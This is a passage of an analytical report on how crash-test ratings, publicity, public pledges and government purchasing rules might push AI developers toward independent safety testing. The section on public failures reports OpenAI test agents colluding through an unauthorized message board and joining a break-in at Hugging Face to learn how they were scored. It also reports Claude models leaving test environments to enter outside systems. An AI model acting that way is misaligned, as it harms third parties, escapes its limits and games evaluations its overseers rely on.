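The new rating covered whiplash and electronic stability control as well as pedestrian protection, so cars would lose stars for more than one reason. But a carmaker that wanted five stars could no longer ignore pedestrian protection.

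Scores then rose. In 2008 barely a quarter of cars had earned more than two pedestrian stars. All 48 models with 2009 results in Euro NCAP (2010) scored above 25% for pedestrian protection, though the Volvo C30 scored only 26%. Eight already met the 60% that five stars would require in 2012. The 2004 version of BMW's 5 Series scored 2 points out of a possible 36, and the 2010 version scored 28, according to the list of cars in Pastor's *Correlation between pedestrian injury severity in real-life crashes...* (2013).

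The European Union adopted a new pedestrian protection regulation in 2009 too, so it is hard to say whether the law or the rating did more. An earlier EU law had applied to new models since October 2005, but the poor scores of 2007 suggest that it required little. Pastor looked for the earlier law's effect in German police records of 7,576 collisions between pedestrians and cars with a Euro NCAP score. A pedestrian hit by a car with 22 points had a 0.37% chance of dying, compared with 0.58% for a car with 5 points. Pastor found no significant effect of the law. However, he had already adjusted for each car's score, so if the law saved lives by making cars score better, he would have attributed that effect to the score.

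The change in 2009 probably needed both the law, which forced every carmaker to do something, and the overall rating, which gave ambitious carmakers a reason to do more. A separate public grade for protecting other people clearly failed, since carmakers largely ignored it for twelve years. European Transport Safety Council figures for 2010 to 2013, reported by Wheels Within Wales, showed that car occupants had gained more than other road users even after the change.

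Ordinary AI customers would probably care little about a grade for dangerous capabilities alone. An AI rating might do better if it combined outside testing with qualities that customers want for themselves, such as privacy and reliability, and withheld its top grades from any developer without adequate outside testing. That would work only if customers already cared about the overall grade. Euro NCAP spent more than a decade making its car safety stars valuable before it made them depend on pedestrian protection.

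### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the closest thing to Euro NCAP for AI developers. It grades companies rather than individual models. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, used 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing.

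The institute's staff gathered company documents, news reports and benchmark results up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within an area as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades for each area. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores.

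| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C+ |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F |

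The broad order is believable, but small differences mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because it scored 2.28 and a C+ is worth 2.3 (one sentence of the institute's report still gives it a C+). Assuming all seven reviewers graded every area, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if about three of them had each raised one grade by one step. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

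A more serious weakness is that the institute mostly grades what companies publish about themselves. It uses some benchmark tests of the models but does not test them for dangerous capabilities, whereas Euro NCAP crash-tests cars itself. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims, so it has to assume that official reports are true, and that it is difficult to distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. Accident records confirm crash ratings, but no equivalent exists for AI, so nobody can yet say whether a company with a C+ is less likely to cause a catastrophe than one with an F.

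Outside testing counts for little in the overall grade. Risk assessment makes up a sixth of the overall score, and testing by independent experts before release is one of its six indicators. If reviewers weighed the six equally, this indicator would make up 1/36 of the overall score. A developer that went from the worst possible mark to an A on it would gain about 0.11 points, while the steps between grades are 0.3 or 0.4 points. Another indicator covers independent review of the company's own evaluations, and the same improvement there would add another 0.11. A reluctant developer could therefore open its models completely to outsiders and still get the same letter grade.

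The index has no minimum like Euro NCAP's either. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud failed risk assessment and still finished above xAI overall, which got a D- in it. Even among the leaders, the risk assessment grade doesn't show differences in outside testing. OpenAI and Anthropic both got a C+, although the institute puts OpenAI first in this area, partly for its range of outside testers, and one reviewer described Anthropic as having a "minimal external footprint".

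Another difficulty, noted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, is that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. The indicators include whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence and whether it answered the institute's own survey. A developer can reasonably object to losing marks on either. But the ranking does not obviously favor the institute's supporters. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Elon Musk was an early supporter, and his company xAI got an F.

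Several other ratings cover mostly narrower questions. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks and last updated its ranking in July 2026. Two projects by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, examined how companies try to avert catastrophe and whether their safety claims are justified. As of summer 2026, neither had received a major update since September 2025. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in 2023 and 2024, grades companies' disclosure. The institute's ratings use SaferAI's indicators and some of Stein-Perlman's research, so they are not fully independent of these others.

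### Whether a grade has changed anyone's testing

No developer has publicly said that it submitted a model to outside testers because of a bad grade. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' "internal discussions". He also pointed out that more than half the companies had answered the latest survey, after little or no interest at first. Tegmark is in a position to know, but he has an interest in the index's success and named no company that had changed its practices. Participation has also stopped growing, with five of eight companies answering the previous survey, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine answering in 2026.

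Meta is the developer most likely to have responded to its grades. It failed the first index in 2024, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum. It rose to a D in December 2025 and a D+ in July 2026. Between those two editions, it brought in Apollo Research to test Muse Spark, having mentioned no outside testing for Llama 4. The timing is consistent with a response to the grades, but other causes could explain the change at least as well. Legal deadlines were approaching in the United States and Europe, and the institute mentions them when describing the fuller safety frameworks that Meta and four other companies published. Meta also had a new and more capable model to launch.

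The companies with the most outside testing began it before anyone graded them. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with the US government in August 2024, several months before the first index appeared.

xAI moved the other way. It got a D in December 2025, and when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked for comment it sent what seemed to be an automated reply: "Legacy media lies". It then failed to answer the survey for the first time since the index began, and its grade fell to an F. This may have had nothing to do with the earlier grade, but it shows how little a developer with a bad grade has to lose by ignoring the next survey.

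Other companies have said little. Google DeepMind replied to the December index with a general promise to keep improving safety as its models advance, and the remaining six did not immediately respond. In 2026 Mistral disputed its grade, telling Axios that the index penalizes open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. Careful businesses do use open-weight models this way, but the argument does not answer the concern about dangerous capabilities, because a criminal who downloads the model can leave the controls out. Mistral also said that independently scrutinized open models are a check on the power of a few companies, which is a good reason for it to welcome a rating based on outside tests.

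Such a rating could start with open-weight models, which can be tested without the developer's consent. For closed models, it could grade how deeply and how early outsiders had tested each one, and how well the safeguards held up. If a developer refused, the rating would list its model as "not independently tested". That would make it harder for customers to mistake silence for an average result, which is the mistake that stops unraveling. The rater would have to publish much more often than twice a year. The index only covered evidence up to 3 June, and by the end of November OpenAI had released two newer flagship models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

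AI ratings also lack a high scorer like the Volvo S40, whose result showed that the standard for cars could be met. No AI company has scored above a C+ overall, so a developer with a D can still say that the standard is unrealistic, as carmakers did in early 1997.

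## Publicity and public pledges

A low grade hurts a company only if buyers compare grades, and few AI customers seem to. Publicity puts pressure on a company through people who don't have to compare products, such as journalists, legislators, investors and its own staff. A legislator can act on one alarming story about one company, even if its competitors are no better.

Critics can publicize a bad result or a refusal to allow tests. A bad result, such as film of a collapsing car, gives the public something definite to react to, but somebody has to test the product first. A refusal is easier to report if outsiders learn of it, but it is weaker evidence of a problem, and the maker can end the bad publicity by agreeing to a test that reveals little.

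### Zero stars in India

In 2014 India did not yet require new cars to meet the United Nations' basic crash standards, so makers could legally sell cars there that they could not have sold in Europe. That January Global NCAP published the first independent crash tests of popular Indian cars. Its *Crash Tests Show India’s Cars Are Unsafe* covers five small models that made up about 20% of India's new car sales: the Suzuki-Maruti Alto 800, Tata Nano, Ford Figo, Hyundai i10 and Volkswagen Polo. Global NCAP chose the cheapest version of each, none of which had airbags, and all five got zero stars for protecting adults.

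Volkswagen responded first. It withdrew the version of the Polo without airbags and asked Global NCAP to test a version with two, which earned four stars. Global NCAP had run its tests the previous October and announced Volkswagen's decision together with the results, so the company acted before the public could react. The Polo was also easy to fix because its body had stayed stable in the crash. The bodies of the Alto, Nano and i10 had collapsed so badly that airbags would have done little good, so their makers would have had to redesign them. Global NCAP had offered every maker a second test but reported a new result only for Volkswagen.

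In November Global NCAP gave zero stars to two more cars, the Maruti Suzuki Swift and Nissan's new Datsun Go. Its secretary-general, David Ward, said the Go's body was so weak that "it is pointless to fit an airbag", according to IIHS's *Global NCAP tests show how cars sold in India fall short* (2014). Global NCAP wrote to Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, asking him to withdraw the car. The Indian carmakers' association accused Global NCAP of "scaremongering", and a Nissan vice president had already called the January tests "absurd". Nissan kept the car on sale. But by March 2015, after meetings with Global NCAP, the head of the Datsun brand had agreed to use better steel and fit front airbags, as Global NCAP's *SAFERCARSFORINDIA TIMELINE* records.

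The campaign also affected companies whose cars Global NCAP had not tested. Five days after the November results, Toyota promised airbags on all its Indian models. It later reported that its sales had risen 19% in the eight months after the change, though nobody has shown how much of the increase was due to the airbags.

Bad results reached officials and judges as well as buyers. The senior civil servant at India's road transport ministry called the November results "a wake-up call to industry" and promised a government rating program. In August 2015 a court in the state of Assam temporarily stopped sales of small cars that failed crash tests. India made front and side crash tests compulsory for new models in October 2017, then tightened its airbag rules in stages. The timing suggests that publicity helped bring about a law that covered every carmaker, including those that had ignored the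 publicity. However, the government might have acted anyway, and Global NCAP has an interest in crediting its own campaign.

### What moved Maruti Suzuki

Maruti Suzuki, India's largest carmaker, volunteered no cars for Global NCAP's tests for more than ten years. It could not stop Global NCAP from buying and testing its cars, but it dismissed the results. The table shows its cars' ratings for adult protection. Global NCAP made its test harder in July 2022, so the earlier and later scores are not directly comparable.

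| Published | Tester | Model | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2014 | Global NCAP | Alto 800 | 0 |
| November 2014 | Global NCAP | Swift | 0 |
| 2020 | Global NCAP | S-Presso | 0 |
| December 2022 | Global NCAP | Swift, Ignis, S-Presso | 1 each |
| 2023 | Global NCAP | Alto K10, Wagon R | 2 or fewer |
| November 2024 | Global NCAP | New Dzire | 5 |
| June 2025 | Bharat NCAP | Dzire | 5 |
| June 2025 | Bharat NCAP | Baleno | 4 |
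| December 2025 | Global NCAP | Celerio | 3 |
| December 2025 | Global NCAP | Ciaz | 1 |

At first Maruti had little commercial reason to care about crash-test ratings. In *NCAP (rating) globally is a marketing tool*, its head of engineering, C. V. Raman, told Barooah that only about 5% of the Swifts Maruti sold had an airbag. Raman compared stars to fuel economy, saying buyers could choose more or less of either, and denied that a zero-star car was unsafe.

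Later bad results brought similar replies. When the S-Presso got zero stars, Maruti said that safety "cannot be left to the opinion of any self-proclaimed party", according to RushLane's *Maruti Suzuki Counters Global NCAP Report*. By June 2022 the government was preparing its own rating program, Bharat NCAP. Maruti's chairman, R. C. Bhargava, told Mohile (2022), in *Will go for Bharat NCAP 'star rating' only if customer wants it*, that the company would seek Bharat NCAP's ratings only if customers wanted them. He added that carmakers had to follow government regulations but could disregard private organizations' standards.

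Bhargava was no more conciliatory that December, after three more of Maruti's cars got one star each. Autocar Professional's *Maruti Suzuki's RC Bhargava raises concerns over Global NCAP tests* (2022) quotes the chairman as saying that NCAP standards would have no significant effect on the number of accidents, and that airbag makers largely funded the tests. The first claim misses the point, since most of the test measures whether people survive an accident. Global NCAP calls the second false, and in 2016 it named two charitable foundations as its main funders. Maruti made a stronger point when it said that its cars met Indian crash standards, which by then matched Europe's, but a car can meet such standards and still earn no stars.

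Maruti changed its position in 2023. Rahul Bharti, its head of corporate affairs, welcomed Bharat NCAP as "authentic and objective" and promised at least three models for the first round of tests, 91Wheels reported. The program was voluntary, according to Autocar Professional's *Bharat NCAP to be launched on August 22*, and its procedures were nearly identical to Global NCAP's. Maruti had accepted almost the same test from a different tester, which suggests that the government's backing mattered.

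It mattered less than Bharti's promise implied. Testing was due to begin in October 2023, but Maruti's first two Bharat NCAP results came out only in June 2025 (Maruti Suzuki, 2025), and only one of those cars, the Baleno, was among the three models named in 2023. By then Maruti had already shown that it was willing to use a private tester when it expected a good result. In November 2024 it volunteered the new Dzire and the outgoing version to Global NCAP, a private body that it had spent years dismissing. The new car got five stars and the old one got two. Merchant (2024), in *Why Maruti’s Dzire was tested by GNCAP and not BNCAP*, explains that Global NCAP was better known and that its stars would help to sell the car abroad.

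Maruti itself doesn't seem to have explained the change. Sachdev (2024), in *Maruti Suzuki joins rivals in safety race*, called it a "surprise pivot" and attributed it to constant criticism, more safety-conscious buyers, and competitors such as Tata and Hyundai that advertised their cars' safety. Barretto (2025), in *Maruti Suzuki is finally looking beyond fuel efficiency*, also attributed it to customers' growing interest in safety.

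There is some evidence of pressure from competitors. Tata's Nano was among the first zero-star cars, but in December 2018 its Nexon became the first Indian-made car to earn five stars from Global NCAP. Autocar Professional linked Tata's crash ratings to its rising market share. By October 2022 the five best-selling five-star cars, all made by Tata or Mahindra, had sold more than 900,000 units (Dalvi, 2022, *India's top five Global NCAP five-star-rated cars sell over 900,000 units*). Four of the five were SUVs, which Indian buyers were turning to anyway, so the ratings don't explain all of those sales. In 2022 an industry executive also told Mohile that safety was still not among buyers' top five criteria.

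The most plausible account is that bad publicity worked slowly and indirectly. It taught some buyers what the stars meant, and rival makers then found that they could use good ratings to sell cars. The law helped by requiring every maker to fit airbags and pass a crash test, which reduced the extra cost of earning a good rating. Maruti volunteered once it had a car that would do well, nearly 11 years after the Alto's zero-star rating. By July 2026 it had five models with five stars from Bharat NCAP, according to Maruti Suzuki (2026). Even so, Global NCAP's *Mixed results for Maruti Suzuki* (2025) called the Ciaz's one-star rating "extremely disappointing".

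Global NCAP could keep pressuring Maruti for so long because it never needed the company's permission to test its cars. Outsiders can rarely produce the equivalent of a zero-star result for a closed AI model unless something goes wrong in public.

### When an AI model fails in public

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a failure of this kind. OpenAI could hardly have kept it secret, because the victim was another company. OpenAI let two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days. METR reported in August that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be finding out how OpenAI scored the evaluation they were taking.

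METR published these findings even though they embarrassed OpenAI, so the investigation was more than a public relations exercise. But the investigators arrived only after the harm had occurred. OpenAI may also have wanted help understanding what had happened, so publicity may not have been its only reason for letting them in. METR's six days gave it no right to examine OpenAI's next model, whereas Global NCAP could buy the next Datsun as easily as the first.

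Other developers had similar failures. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by the end of September Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own. When several companies report the same kind of failure, the public has less reason to single one out and more reason to ask for rules that cover them all.

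Staff can publicize problems that outsiders can't find. On 29 September the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story appeared while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was on stage presenting new products (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Such stories show that a company's own assurances are unreliable, which is a good argument for outside testing. They can't replace outside testing, because they depend on an insider knowing about a problem and being willing to talk.

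Investors seem harder to alarm. Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI said it would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", but was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. A warning about the whole technology gives investors little reason to prefer one developer to another. A failed test or a large lawsuit at a single company might worry them more.

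### The letter about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The clearest attempt to shame a developer over missing information about tests came in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter to Google DeepMind. The letter was organized by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers had promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and risks, and to explain what part outsiders, including governments, played in assessing them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It published a short safety document about three weeks later and a detailed one only on 28 April, which mentioned outside testers but did not name them. The signatories called this a failure to honor the Seoul promises.

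Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. It had earlier defended the delay by describing the March release as experimental, although it had made the model available to free users within days. But when TIME magazine asked about the letter, Google gave some of the missing details, saying that its outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. UK AISI had also received the model, but only after its release.

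So the letter, or the journalist's questions about it, led to the disclosure of names that Google's safety documents had left out, and of the fact that the British government's testers had come too late to influence the launch. In November 2025, when Google announced its next major model, Gemini 3, it said that it had given UK AISI early access and named the same three companies as outside assessors. The parliamentarians would have wanted this, but Google may have planned it already, and it had other reasons to cooperate with the government of Britain, where DeepMind is based.

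The letter was effective because Google had made a fairly specific promise. The Seoul commitments allowed the signatories to accuse Google of breaking its word, which makes a better news story than saying only that it ought to name its testers. But the promise was only to explain whether and how outsiders took part in testing, so a developer could have kept it by openly saying that none had.

### The White House accord

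On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology executives signed a new set of promises called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI). Five of the executives came from AI developers: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth, Jensen Huang, runs the chipmaker Nvidia.

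The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes most of the wording. First, the company must have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, during both training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats. These controls must also ensure that the models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways", a phrase that Mascellino connects to the summer's incidents. An internal team must then check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.

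In the third layer, each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

The outsider's task under this wording is to check the company's controls. An auditor could satisfy the accord either by re-running dangerous-capability tests on an unreleased model with its safeguards off, or by reading the company's test reports and interviewing the staff who wrote them. The four layers don't require the company to publish the auditor's findings, and each company can choose its own auditor.

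Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signers had already adopted several of the accord's practices, and that existing controls had not prevented the break-in at Hugging Face.

The accord's origin helps explain why its terms are so modest. According to press reports summarized in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg suggested the accord and circulated the draft, and Huang helped gather support. Three months earlier, Meta had been the only major American developer without a government testing agreement, so it had an obvious interest in an accord that let it select its own evaluator. However, a more ambitious draft might have won fewer signatures, and both Zuckerberg and Amodei called the accord "a start".

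Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed. This made news, as public refusals tend to, but it is weak evidence of either company's attitude to testing. Microsoft had agreed in May to let the government test its models, which could be a more demanding commitment than anything in the accord. Both companies had also joined earlier White House pledges in July 2023. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that those pledges, too, called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

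The accord originally had no timetable. On 3 December the White House published dates that the six companies had agreed with its AI task force, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, sets out:

| What each company promised | Due by the end of |
|---|---|
| A team of its own staff to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| An outside auditor, hired but not necessarily at work | December 2026 |
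| A public plan and schedule for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal only) | January 2027 |

The commitments remain voluntary. The accord sets no penalty for breaking them and no date by which an auditor must finish its work. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it nothing to examine until the summer, and still meet the deadline.

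### Whether public pledges hold

Trump called the accord "morally binding", so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation. The case for such pledges is that they make backsliding visible. Critics can hold a company to its own words, as the parliamentarians did with Google, and a deadline makes this easier. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, and any company without one will have broken a promise it made less than a month earlier.

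The record of earlier pledges is discouraging. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios.

The reviewers could notice the backsliding only because the companies had published their commitments. But it does not seem to have hurt the companies much. Anthropic still came first in the index, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. A company that rewrites a promise before it has to act on it does not quite break its word, and the rewrite makes a less interesting story than a broken promise would. When four leading companies do this, each can also point out that the other three did the same.

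A promise to allow outside testing might last longer than a promise to pause. A developer that pauses could lose its place among the leaders, while UK AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took only four days. The accord is also a joint text, so a signer can't quietly revise it the way it could revise its own policy. But a signer can interpret words like "robust" and "independent" loosely, and critics will find it hard to prove that a weak audit breaks the accord.

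A pledge can also reduce the pressure for anything stronger. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said after the signing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord states that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense, but politicians who oppose binding rules for developers can now cite it as proof that such rules are unnecessary. In India, Global NCAP asked the carmakers' association in 2015 to adopt crash standards voluntarily. Global NCAP's timeline records no such commitment, and the compulsory tests arrived two years later. If the association had signed a vague promise, the government might have waited longer.

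The accord would be more useful if each company published its auditor's name, the models the auditor examined, the access it had and the date of its report. None of this would reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Outsiders could then see which companies had agreed to a serious evaluation, and journalists could ask the others why they had not.

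## Requirements set by buyers and insurers

A large buyer can set a procurement condition, which is a rule that it will not buy any product without a good enough test result. A developer that ignores the condition loses sales as well as reputation. A government can set one without passing a law, because it is only deciding what to buy. The pressure on a developer depends on how much it sells to the buyers who set the condition.

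### Australia's five-star fleets

From July 2011, Australia's federal government required five ANCAP stars for the passenger cars in its fleet. From July 2012, it required four stars for light commercial vehicles, such as vans and pickup trucks. ANCAP (2011) expected the rule to affect far more cars than the government bought, because corporate fleets, many of them public, made up around half of new vehicle sales. The government also sold its cars after two or three years, so families could buy them second-hand.

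That half includes many fleets that had no such rule in 2011. Governments alone buy much less. ANCAP (2024) put purchases by all Australian governments at 34,500 vehicles a year, about 3% of a market of roughly 1.2 million. The condition became powerful because other buyers copied it. Every state and territory government now has a five-star policy, as do many companies. ANCAP's public ratings made the rule easy to copy, since a company could adopt it without hiring anyone who understood crash tests.

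By May 2012 the mining company BHP Billiton had gone further than the government. The Motor Report's *BHP Billiton Announces 5-Star Safety Requirement For Entire Fleet* describes a five-star requirement for both cars and utes across the company's worldwide operations. Only 18% of the light commercial models on sale in Australia qualified. BHP had a direct interest in safety ratings because its workers rode in the vehicles, and about a third of work-related deaths that led to compensation involved a vehicle.

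Three of the country's best-selling utes, the Toyota HiLux, Nissan Navara and Mitsubishi Triton, then had four stars. Four stars met the Commonwealth's requirement, so its rule gave the makers no reason to improve these utes, but BHP could no longer buy them. GoAuto's *HiLux boosted by five-star rating* (2013) and NZTA's *Nine more vehicles join ANCAP’s 5-star constellation* give the dates for the HiLux. Drive's *Crunch time for Nissan Navara, Mitsubishi Triton, Toyota Prado, Mitsubishi Pajero Sport* gives those for the Navara and Triton.

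| Ute | Stars in May 2012 | Five-star version |
|---|---|---|
| HiLux 4x4, single and extra cab | 4 | Built from August 2013 |
| HiLux 4x4, dual cab | 4 | Built from November 2013 |
| Triton | 4 | Tested in 2015 |
| Navara | 4 | Tested in 2015 |

The Toyota HiLux, which had held four stars since 2006, is the best evidence that the fleets' rules worked. Toyota confirmed a five-star upgrade at about the time of BHP's announcement, and GoAuto's *Toyota HiLux to go five stars in 2013* (2012) linked the decision to pressure from business fleets. BHP was only the latest company with such a rule, so Toyota may have started planning the upgrade before BHP's announcement. Toyota already fitted stability control and curtain airbags to its more expensive HiLuxes, so the upgrade did not need new technology. ANCAP's chairman, Lauchlan McIntosh, complained in GoAuto's *Utes still need work on safety, says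 watchdog* (2013) that the five stars could have come much sooner.

Other causes probably contributed. Three competitors, the Ford Ranger, Mazda BT-50 and Volkswagen Amarok, already had five stars. A manager at Toyota New Zealand told the NZ Herald that the company would add the safety equipment in a major facelift already due in 2013. ANCAP said that stability control would become compulsory on all new vehicles in November 2013, though the rule may have reached commercial vehicles later than cars. But that requirement would not explain the better knee protection or the seat-belt reminders. The facelift probably determined when Toyota upgraded the HiLux, and the fleets gave it a good reason to aim for five stars.

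Toyota upgraded the HiLux in stages. The single-cab and extra-cab four-wheel drives got five stars first, and Carsales' *Toyota HiLux 4x4 earns five-star ANCAP rating* said fleets with strict safety rules could now buy them. The dual cabs, which were popular with families, got five stars three months later, perhaps because they needed a new belt for the middle rear seat. The two-wheel drives still had four stars.

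The Triton and Navara are weaker evidence. Their 2015 ratings are the ones they still held in 2022, so earlier versions may have earned five stars before then. If not, their makers took three years to respond, long enough that an ordinary redesign could explain the change.

### Ratings that expire, and the unrated RAV4

A five-star safety rating in Australia used to last as long as the model stayed on sale. From January 2023 ANCAP limited ratings to six years, not counting the year of the test, and more than a dozen models were about to lose theirs. Drive pointed out that a mine with a five-star rule would admit a ute delivered in December 2022 but turn away an identical one delivered a month later. Drive repeatedly asked the makers whether they would upgrade the affected vehicles, and none said yes. Most seemed likely to sell them unrated until the next model was ready.

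In 2024 the Commonwealth cut its own limit on the age of a car's ANCAP rating from six years to three. ANCAP makes its tests harder every three years, so an older rating may be a poor guide to how a car would do under the current ones. Only 58 of the models on sale at the time qualified. The Department of Finance's *Vehicle selection policy* lets officials buy a vehicle that doesn't qualify if they justify it in a written business case, and exempts vehicles for police operations, defense and national security.

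The rule affected Toyota when it launched a new version of its popular RAV4 SUV in March 2026 without a rating. Toyota told WhichCar that it had designed the car for the 2025 tests, but production changes had pushed the launch into 2026, when harder tests applied. Fleets account for about 40% of RAV4 sales. Fleet Auto News reported that many government fleets had put their orders on hold, though most were rescheduling deliveries rather than canceling them.

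Toyota could sell the new RAV4 without a rating. Ten days after it began supplying dealers, it had more than 10,000 orders. It still planned to update the car and have it tested at the end of 2026, so the rating requirement seems to have influenced its plans without stopping the launch. AutoTrader NZ's *New RAV4 launches without ANCAP rating, five-star result expected later in 2026* says cars delivered before the test will stay unrated for life. After Hyundai's Kona got four stars in 2023, many government fleets could not buy it, but Fleet Auto News says it sold very well to private buyers.

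A product can also lack a result because the tester hasn't got to it yet. ANCAP, for example, can't afford to test every car. Testers are scarcer in AI, so a small developer could lose a contract because no evaluator had time for its model, unless the buyer also paid for more testing.

Carmakers and some fleet managers complain that five-star rules are crude. Mitsubishi's Yoshiki Masuda, who led work on the Triton, told Fleet Auto News that fleets in most countries, including in Europe, were happy with four stars. The equipment needed for a fifth star adds cost and weight. Carsales reported that the Toyota Yaris's entry price rose by nearly A$7,000 when it gained extra airbags and better automatic braking, and that higher prices might push some buyers into less safe cars. Fleet Auto News also reported a complaint that organizations treat the stars as a complete safety policy and neglect driver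 training, fatigue and maintenance.

These are good reasons to consider four stars, or to do more than check a rating, but weaker reasons to give up a fixed minimum. Toyota says the unrated RAV4 is the safest car it has ever made. That may be true, but a purchasing officer would be relying on Toyota's word. Some fleets do make exceptions. Banks and insurers, for example, kept buying the Toyota Corolla after its rating expired.

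### What governments require of AI sellers

The closest American counterpart to the Commonwealth's rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 and applies when an agency buys a product with a large language model as a material feature and uses it with government data. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses. The government can also suspend use of the model at any time. The seller has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the model's guardrails.

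The government may test a model, but the seller doesn't need a test result to win the contract. An automated check would also presumably cover only the product as sold, with its safeguards on. The clause may still help testers because it overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A developer's ban on probing its safeguards would then presumably not bind the government.

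The American military has used its buying power to try to remove restrictions on models. In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The first draft of GSA's clause included a similar right to use a contractor's AI, but the June version removed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

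California's guidelines, first issued in 2024, ask sellers to disclose generative AI in their products and ask the buying department to assess the risk. The European Union has optional model contract clauses for public bodies, based on its AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment. None of these terms makes an independent test of dangerous capabilities a condition of sale.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their contracts, with the strictest ones for fields such as health and defense. A contract could specify one of their four levels of assurance, just as BHP specified five ANCAP stars. They suggest the first level, which matches the best current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. But someone would first have to accredit the auditors and make sure they applied the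 levels consistently.

An AI evaluation result would also need to be valid for much less than three years, since an audit's conclusions can become misleading within weeks. GSA's seven-day notice could help if a reported change also triggered a new test.

The condition would have to cover more than the product the government buys. Toyota brought some HiLuxes up to five stars and left others at four, and an AI developer could similarly submit the model it sells to agencies while withholding a more capable one that only its own staff use. A government could prevent this by requiring tests of the seller's most capable models, including any the government doesn't intend to buy.

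### Excluding models by origin

Some American politicians want the government to reject models because of where they come from. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Its 12 recommendations include systematically evaluating these models and barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The federal ban would allow narrow waivers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

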